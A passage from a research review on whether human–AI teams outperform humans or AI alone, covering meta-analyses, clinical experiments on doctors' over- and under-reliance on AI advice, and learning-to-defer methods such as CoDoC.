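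Teams did worst on tasks with purely numerical data, where they trailed their better member by 1.08, although only 24 results came from such tasks. With images, they did about as well as their better member (0.07). Meehl's formulas also used numerical records, so it is perhaps unsurprising that human judgement added least on those tasks.

### Explanations, displayed confidence and feedback

Designers often have an AI explain its answer or show its confidence to help people judge its advice. Neither feature made a significant difference to the average result. Teams trailed their better member by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them, and by 0.12 with displayed confidence and 0.29 without it. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to study how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the 106 experiments had fixed that division in advance.

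It may be too early to judge explanations from these experiments. People can learn which explanations to trust only by finding out afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined all 74 papers and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

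When participants had explanations but no such feedback, teams trailed their better member by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, teams led by 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback is a plausible reason for the difference, but the second figure comes from only 24 results in four papers. No experiment varied feedback alone, so the tasks that came with feedback may have suited teams better.

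Berger and colleagues also cite a more basic complaint by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that many such experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right response. If so, the experiments are poor evidence that people are bad at using advice. They may still be a fair guide to jobs where workers learn the right answer months later or never, since those workers are no better informed than the participants.

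### How far the average can be trusted

The results vary so much that the average is a weak guide to any particular case. About 98% of the variation between them reflects real differences between experiments and conditions, and the rest is sampling error. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of teams like these would truly beat the better of the human and the AI working alone. Knowing which of the two was better alone doesn't remove much of the spread. Among the results where the AI was better, real differences still account for 98% of the variation.

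The average changes little when any single result, experiment or paper is left out, staying between −0.28 and −0.19. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes, is unlikely to explain a negative average, because it should favour experiments in which the team won. Standard checks found no sign of it in the comparison with the better member, but they did find signs in the comparison with the person alone, so 0.64 may be too high.

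Many participants were online workers paid by the task, who had little experience with the work and perhaps little reason to do it well. Teams trailed their better member by 0.29 in experiments with these workers and by 0.14 in the rest, but the difference wasn't significant. Teams with experts did no better on average than teams with non-experts (−0.23 for both), though the range for experts included a small gain. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and none had participants handle several tasks at once, as doctors and caseworkers have to.

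The experiments are also old by the standards of AI, and almost none involved anything like a current language model. Teams' average performance relative to their better member was −0.56 in experiments published in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the last two years alone show no overall effect. The improvement might mean researchers were learning to design better teams, but the type of AI mattered too. Teams using simple statistical models trailed by 0.59, while those using deep learning were about level (−0.02).

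### Whether "the better of the two" is a fair standard

In each experiment, the researchers tested both the person and the AI to learn which was better, but a manager may not know. Always choosing the AI would have been no better than using a team, as teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone on average. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, states that teams didn't surpass AI systems on their own, which is true only in the sense that this lead fell just short of statistical significance. Always choosing the person would have been clearly worse than using a team.

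On average, teams scored 0.23 below the better of the human or AI working alone and 1.14 above the weaker. As a rough estimate, choosing one of them to work alone therefore beats using a team only if the manager picks the better one more than about 83% of the time (1.14 ÷ 1.37). That is hard to do by guessing, but quite achievable for an organisation that can test both on a few hundred past cases. The −0.23 is best read as the performance lost by using a team instead of running that test and acting on it.

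The standard is also slightly too harsh statistically. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the team has to beat that higher score. This matters most when the two are close in ability.

One referee raised a different objection, recorded in *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's published file of referee comments and replies. The referee argued that people supervise strong AI systems mainly to catch rare, disastrous errors, which average performance doesn't measure. An error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by their severity. They couldn't apply such measures to experiments that had reported only averages, so the objection still applies to their results. A human–AI team could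 be less accurate than the AI alone and still be the safer choice, but these data can't show how often that happens.

Peer review also changed the paper's scope and terminology. The first version covered only 25 papers, and the editors asked for more. The revision introduced the term "weak synergy" for a team that beat only one of its members. Another referee objected that a strong tool helping a weaker person hardly counts as synergy, since Google and Word do the same. The published version instead uses "augmentation" for an improvement over the person alone.

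### Later reviews

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using almost entirely new experiments. As of October 26, 2026, people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, based on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results also had a score for the AI alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), or 0.20 lower without the outlying experiments.

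The apparent progress of 2022 and 2023 didn't continue, which is some evidence that more capable AI doesn't produce complementarity by itself, although the two collections differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The newer collection also suggests that the two main patterns from 2024 are partly the same pattern. AI alone did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well as people on creation tasks, so teams may do worse on decisions largely because the AI is stronger there.

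Two other patterns differ from 2024. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over the person alone, and dividing the work in advance was associated with better results on both comparisons. These are correlations, and some will have arisen by chance because so many features were tested without correcting for the number of tests.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this review, including screening 15,495 records, reading the papers and extracting the numbers. A model from a different company then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. A more serious limitation is that the review includes only peer-reviewed papers. These take months or years to appear, so many of the experiments will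 have used models well behind the current ones.

Reviews of medical research can look much more favorable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 140 studies, 121 of which reported positive findings. But "positive" could mean that staff liked the system or saved time, and Strong and colleagues warn against treating the count as an estimate of how well teams perform. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The review cites another analysis, of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon.

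*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models. In studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone, and the two together, the team did not consistently beat the model alone. The model's help improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

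### A team that won at ordering stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* is a recent exception to the average. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop, with demand taken from real clothing sales. Some orders arrived late, and some never arrived. The score was profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

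| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| A conventional algorithm | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

The team scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of person and model. (The 0.484 is slightly above the model's 0.482 because the researchers took the better of the two in each of three games and then averaged.) The "human alone" here is the person in the second row, who had the algorithm's advice, because many firms order stock that way today. The result therefore shows that adding a language model to an existing system of people and software raised the score, and that removing the people would have lowered it. It can't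 show how the team compares with an unaided person, who might have done worse without the algorithm's advice or, since the algorithm scored only 0.376, better.

The average score of human–AI pairs can also beat both the AI's score and the average of people working alone, even when no pair outperforms its better member. Suppose one person would score 60 alone, another 90, and the AI 80. If the first person copies the AI and the second ignores it, they score 80 and 90, which only matches the better member of each pair. Their average of 85 still beats the AI's 80 and the people's solo average of 75.

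*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tests for complementarity by comparing each person's score when using the model to the better of their solo score and the model's. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so the researchers could estimate only the average gain and a minimum share of people who gained. The average gain was clearly positive in one game (0.048) and indistinguishable from zero in the other two (−0.012 and 0.022). The minimum share of participants who did better with the model than either would have done alone ranged from 30% to 60% across the games. Losses by other participants must have offset some of these gains.

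The participants helped most when they noticed something the model had missed. In one game, lost orders still appeared as stock on its way, and people ordered more while the model sometimes did not. Conditions were favourable compared with those in the pooled experiments. The person and the model were almost equally good, and players saw demand and profit after every order, so they could learn when to depart from the advice. When participants could only send the model guidance every few periods, instead of making each decision themselves, the result was no better than leaving the model alone.

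## How doctors use right and wrong AI advice in experiments

The players in the inventory game helped most when they noticed something the model had missed, and hospitals expect the same of doctors who work with AI. The pooled averages can't show how well doctors do this, because following wrong advice can lower a team's score as much as rejecting right advice. Some researchers have therefore controlled when the advice is wrong and recorded how doctors respond.

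### A heart-sound AI that kept getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

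Half the physicians saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. The accuracy of the second group's first, unaided answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. But average accuracy with the AI, across both groups, fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. With the AI's help, physicians did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it.

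Each case had only two possible answers, and the AI's answer was always wrong in the last block of ten, so physicians could be right there only by rejecting its advice. They followed the wrong advice 42% of the time. A physician who was usually right unaided would have disagreed with most of those ten recommendations. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 noticed it even when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

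Some of the physicians may have blamed themselves for their disagreements with the AI. In the group that answered first, the physicians' confidence in their first answers fell even though the accuracy of those answers held up. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Blaming themselves would have been reasonable, because nobody told them which answers were right, and a person who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate has good reason to doubt her own hearing.

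### Labels that outlasted the evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that gave a total of 223 physicians feedback on their decisions. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

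| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

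In the first experiment, the labels looked true partly because physicians acted on them. Physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered (about 65% against 48%, given the rates in the table). To recognize this effect, a physician had to ignore the overall recovery rates and compare only treated patients across the labels.

The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because patients with either label recovered equally often, whether or not they were treated. On average, a physician left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those 19 recover anyway. The physicians still rated the drug as close to moderately effective for this group, and as more effective for patients with the other label.

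How much of this depends on AI is less clear. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better, and neither experiment had a group of physicians who saw no labels. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users who weren't told the labels came from an AI. They also accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease and has learned to follow protocols. That could justify the treatment decisions but not the ratings, because by then the physicians had seen whether each of 60 patients recovered.

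### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest experiment in this area found nearly the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and state the probability of various findings. Some readings came with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (which the AI had never seen), some with both and some with neither. The ground truth was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

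The AI was a real academic model from 2019. It was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a finding from patients without it. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have beaten 86% of them, so teamwork could have helped. Giving the radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Giving them the AI's probabilities produced no significant improvement, even though their answers moved 18% closer to those probabilities. Carelessness is unlikely to be the reason, since a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for the hospital.

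To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It works with odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is as likely as not, and the AI's output should multiply the odds by ten. Her estimate should rise from 50% to 91%, but with a weight of 0.26 it rises only to about 65%. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance "automation neglect".

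Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a person who moves too little, but always in the right direction, still ends up better off. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists also double-counted evidence by treating the AI's probability as independent of what they had already seen on the X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has seen the same shadow as the AI and already puts the chance at 50%. The AI's lower estimate gives her no reason to go higher and perhaps some reason to go lower. If she counts it as fresh evidence, she will go higher, to about 59% with the weight above.

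The experiment's results fit this account. When the AI gave a probability of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probabilities on average, although ideally combining the two estimates would have lowered them. Their accuracy got worse in this range but improved when the AI was confident that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what the double-counting theory predicts. In a quarter of the readings, the theory predicts that the AI should help, and the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22%, it predicts that the AI should do harm, and the error rose by 0.042. In the rest, where the theory allows either result, the error rose by 0.032. These gains and losses almost cancel, so the AI brings no benefit on average. That finding is solid because it comes directly from the randomised comparison. The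 two weights depend on the model's assumptions, such as that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture all the information she has in common with the AI.

### How one profession can show both failures

A doctor can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI without changing her attitude to it. If she accepts the AI's advice in half of all disagreements, whatever the case, she will follow it in half the disagreements where it is wrong and reject it in half of those where it is right. Both errors occur because she can't tell when the AI is right, and which one a study reports depends largely on how often its AI is wrong.

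In the heart-sound study, physicians both rejected right advice and accepted wrong advice. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so they could have scored 90% by copying it. They scored 81%, which means they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how often they caught its one error. About half an hour later, the same physicians accepted 42% of its wrong answers. Telling them to trust the AI more would have improved their accuracy at the start but reduced it by the end.

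The experiments also differed in how much evidence doctors had besides the AI's advice, and those with less would be expected to rely on the advice more. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were doing their ordinary job with familiar kinds of images. The physicians treating a made-up disease had only the AI's label until patients began to recover. The heart-sound group was somewhere in between. On average they rated their skill with a stethoscope at 3 out of 5, and few of them had worked with digital recordings before.

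AI advice can sway radiologists even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

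The form of the advice may explain part of the contrast. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a single category they could adopt, while Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities and had to decide how much to adjust their own estimates. The errors on the chest X-rays were also a real AI's mistakes, whereas the researchers chose which mammograms to mislabel. No experiment has varied these features one at a time with the same radiologists, so their relative importance is unknown.

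### Who judges first

The best-known evidence for making people commit to an answer before they see advice comes from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including requiring an initial decision. In their experiment with 199 people, these "cognitive forcing" methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least.

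In the heart-sound study, having physicians answer before they saw the AI's recommendation didn't improve accuracy. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the last block, physicians who answered first scored 52% and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%, the reverse of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The first answers of the 52% group were more accurate than their final ones, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones.

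The reversal is weak evidence because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap between the groups, so the order may have made no difference in the last block alone. The mismatched sounds and pictures in that block could also have affected the groups differently. The study does show that an initial judgement offers little protection when the person doubts it.

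Making an initial judgement can also lead people to reject more advice overall. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. That would fit the under-reliance in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, where clinicians always answered first. Whether doctors should answer before seeing the AI's advice therefore probably depends on which error a hospital most needs to prevent. Answering first may have other benefits, such as keeping doctors' skills in use.

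### Explanations and displayed confidence

The pooled experiments found no significant average benefit from explanations, and studies of doctors suggest why the effect might be small. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, part of a published exchange about an experiment with physicians, covers 359 cases in which the AI was right and the physician had at first been wrong. Of these, 170 still ended in error with the AI's answer alone, and 160 did with an explanation added. The explanation prevented ten errors, or 3% of the cases, so most of the under-reliance remained. Among the best performers, the number of wrong diagnoses rose from 26 without AI to 38 with AI and its explanations.

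Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image the AI relied on, are another common form of explanation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gave an answer, then saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from right advice (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong advice (9.6). These figures combine the effects of the heatmap and the decision, so they don't show whether the heatmap helped people spot the AI's errors, though people clearly didn't spot all of them. A heatmap can look plausible even when the AI's answer is wrong, and people still see that answer beside it. Some designs show only the evidence and leave the answer out.

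The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment always saw the AI's probabilities, so they could tell when it was unsure, yet its advice did the most harm in those cases. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, though both judgments rely on the same X-ray, will see even an uncertain prediction as a reason to change their own estimate. The results would support showing radiologists only the AI's confident predictions, but even when those predictions helped, the AI alone did better than radiologists using it.

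Doctors' confidence is not a reliable warning that AI advice is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with whether the AI's suggestion was right.

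### Experience and self-knowledge

Experts know more, so they have less to gain from right advice and should be better at recognising wrong advice. The mammogram experiment supports the second point. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, a large drop but much smaller than the inexperienced group's.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) had six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists look for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces, first unaided and then, at least four weeks later, with a commercial AI's markings. A panel of three senior radiologists supplied the ground truth. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the panel, the students scored 0.59 unaided, the AI 0.67 and the dental radiologists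 0.75.

The AI improved the students' accuracy significantly, raising the odds of a more accurate rating by 21%. The dentists' and radiologists' results didn't change significantly, although the radiologists' agreement fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. We would expect this pattern if everyone moved towards the AI's ratings, because that would make weaker readers more accurate and stronger ones less accurate. But with six people in a group, the study could easily have missed a real effect on the dentists or the radiologists. The session with AI always came second, so some of the students' improvement could have come from practice. All three groups became more confident with the AI, including the two whose accuracy had not improved.

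A second dental study from 2026 found no gain from AI advice for either faculty or students. In *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss around the roots of teeth. Those without AI were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for those who saw the AI's markings on the image and 84.4% for those who read its advice as text. The differences were not statistically significant, so the title overstates the result. Students who saw the markings agreed more with wrong advice on certain difficult teeth, but a few such differences can turn up by chance when researchers compare many teeth. Faculty members who saw the markings reported lower confidence than students did.

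Job title is a crude measure of skill. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, everyone was a qualified radiologist, but only 48% improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to examine who gained. Overall, accuracy across 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Gains were larger among radiologists who were less accurate without the AI and among those who were better calibrated, meaning here that their average confidence was close to their average accuracy.

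Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI only when compared with others of similar accuracy. This makes sense, because someone who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer. But the associations are small. A radiologist whose calibration was one standard deviation better than average gained about half a percentage point more, and the association was no longer significant with a more detailed measure of calibration. The associations also do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

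### Trials of language models in diagnosis

The systems described so far each did one narrow task, such as reading an X-ray. A language model can discuss a whole case, and a doctor can question it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources. Half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

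The physicians appear to have severely under-relied on GPT-4, though the comparison isn't quite fair to them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask. GPT-4 helped more in a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. In that trial, 92 physicians decided what to do next for a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, which is augmentation, but they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial did not show complementarity.

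In both trials the advice was whatever the model produced, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) deliberately added errors to the advice. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI, and they were free to ignore the model. One group received sound recommendations for six cases, and the other received recommendations with errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%, so the course evidently didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

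Wang and colleagues' pooled review also found no consistent complementarity, but the individual trials used models that are now old. The trials are therefore better evidence of how doctors respond to fluent AI advice than of how much current models could help them.

### What vignettes and simulated AI leave out

In an experiment with planted errors, the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, which largely determines whether it helps. In the X-ray study with heatmaps, right advice produced a gain of 13.4 points and wrong advice a loss of 4.8, so the AI helps on average if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For the students, the threshold is about 42%. Most systems in clinical use are presumably far more accurate than that. Dratsch and colleagues' AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and the heart-sound AI's error rate ended at 100%. Such rates are useful for studying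 a malfunction but not for predicting the effect of a working product. People may also respond differently when errors are rare. They might trust the AI more, and so miss a larger share of its errors, while making fewer mistakes overall.

In experiments with written cases or stored images, somebody has also done part of the doctor's work in advance, by choosing which facts to include or taking a usable picture. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes a live experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and an AI analysed the images. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. The operators' decisions about biopsies were right 69.8% of the time before they saw its advice and 69.2% after. Five patients are too few to generalise from, but here the operator's skill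 affected the quality of the advice as well as how it was used, and an experiment with stored images would have missed that.

Most of these experiments also last only a few sessions. In practice, doctors work with the same system for years, hear about some of its mistakes and are held responsible for their own. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. We can't tell from the falling rejection rate alone whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had stopped checking.

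## Experiments on which cases to automate and which to give to people

Doctors in these experiments often couldn't tell when the AI was right. Selective automation spares them some of that judgement, because the hospital decides in advance which cases go to a doctor. It can achieve complementarity without combining the doctor's opinion with the AI's, because each case only has to go to whichever of them is more likely to get it right.

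### Sorting cases by the AI's confidence

In the simplest version, the AI gives each case a calibrated probability, such as the chance that a scan shows a tumour. The hospital sets two thresholds, say 10% and 90%. The AI answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and a doctor reads the scans in between.

The best thresholds depend on the doctor. Automating scans that have a 90% chance of showing a tumour improves accuracy if she would be right on fewer than 90% of those scans, whatever her average accuracy.

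Suppose a doctor and an AI could each read these 1,000 scans:

| Kind of scan | Scans | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 95% confident | 600 | 570 | 480 |
| AI 60% confident, common tumour type | 300 | 180 | 240 |
| AI 60% confident, rare tumour type | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | 760 |

If the AI decides the 600 confident cases and the doctor decides the other 400, they get 850 right (570 + 240 + 40). That is more than either gets right alone, and the doctor has 600 fewer scans to read. But she does worse than the AI on the rare type, so leaving those 100 scans with the AI would raise the total to 870. A rule based only on the AI's confidence can't make this improvement, because the AI is 60% confident about both types.

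The hospital needs past cases with the AI's score and the correct answer, and a rough estimate of the doctor's accuracy, to set up the simple rule. Finding the better rule also requires knowing which cases the doctor gets wrong.

### Training a model to know when the person is better

Methods that use such records go by the name of learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, developed the idea from rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer but pays a fixed penalty each time. A fixed penalty makes sense only if whoever takes over is equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues replaced it with the person's own error on the case, so that training minimises the errors of the whole system:

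total error = the model's errors on the cases it keeps + the person's errors on the cases it passes on

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases. They tested their method on partly artificial data, setting the skill and bias of the simulated decision-makers themselves.

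Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule. The model should pass on a case when

chance that the person is right on this case ≥ chance that the model's best answer is right

One way to apply this rule is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single model that has "defer" as an extra answer. During training, deferring counts as correct whenever the person was right. Training can then focus on the cases the person gets wrong, which helps when the model has little data or can't learn everything. In one test, the simulated expert recognised five of ten image categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for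 the two-model approach.

For each training case, the method needs the correct answer and the person's decision. Human decisions are usually the scarcest part of this data. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had human decisions for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict people's mistakes and applied it to 50,000 more. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a typical human annotator. It handled 52% of the images without a person and got 99.2% of those right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later methods that choose among several experts, cope with missing expert labels and control how much work each expert receives.

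Dividing cases between people and AI can also make decisions less fair than either would make alone. In a test on offensive tweets, a classifier flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated human moderator, the gap was 3 points. When a rule sent each tweet to whichever of the two was more likely to be right, the gap grew to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce the gap.

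Most of these experts were simulations with fixed habits. A real person may behave differently once a machine starts choosing their cases.

### CoDoC: deferral with a finished product

A hospital that buys an AI product usually can't retrain it and may not know how it works. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system developed by researchers at Google and DeepMind that works with such products. The only output it uses from the product is the confidence score. For each past case, it needs that score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the image.

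CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the AI or the clinician does better at each level of the score. It smooths the estimates because a small set of records may contain only a few dozen cancers. It then passes a case to the clinician if the score falls in a range where clinicians do better, which is usually in the middle. Dvijotham and Cemgil say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) that a few hundred examples are typically enough.

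The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle the result.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women wrongly flagged | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% | 0 |
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 3.9% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

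CoDoC therefore matched double reading on cancers found, raised fewer false alarms and needed a third of the human work. (The headline figure is a 25% reduction in false positives, though the rates in the table imply about 20%.)

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka, Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them but did not help the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers tuned CoDoC on the same cases they used to score it and allowed it to defer to radiologists in up to ten separate ranges of confidence scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. So for the strongest products, the confidence score could not be used to identify a group of patients for whom radiologists were clearly better. A rule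 that also used information from the X-ray might make that possible.

All these results come from historical records. The clinicians had read the mammograms as part of their ordinary work, before CoDoC sorted them. If clinicians received only the cases where an AI's prediction was uncertain, they might become more suspicious or more careful, or tire sooner. Testing this requires an experiment in which people receive the sorted cases.

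### How accurate people are at each level of AI confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on fact-checking. The figures here are from the paper's August 2026 revision. The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and each statement had a Google search link beside it. They gave a probability that the statement was true, which also counted as a "true" or "false" answer, and then saw the correct answer.

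Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They could also win $20 in a lottery, and their chance of winning rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they stated.

The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without internet access. The researchers grouped statements by the model's raw score and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. This calibrated the AI's probabilities, and the researchers told participants so in the instructions.

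In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. From their answers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a curve, V(x):

V(x) = the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing an AI probability of x

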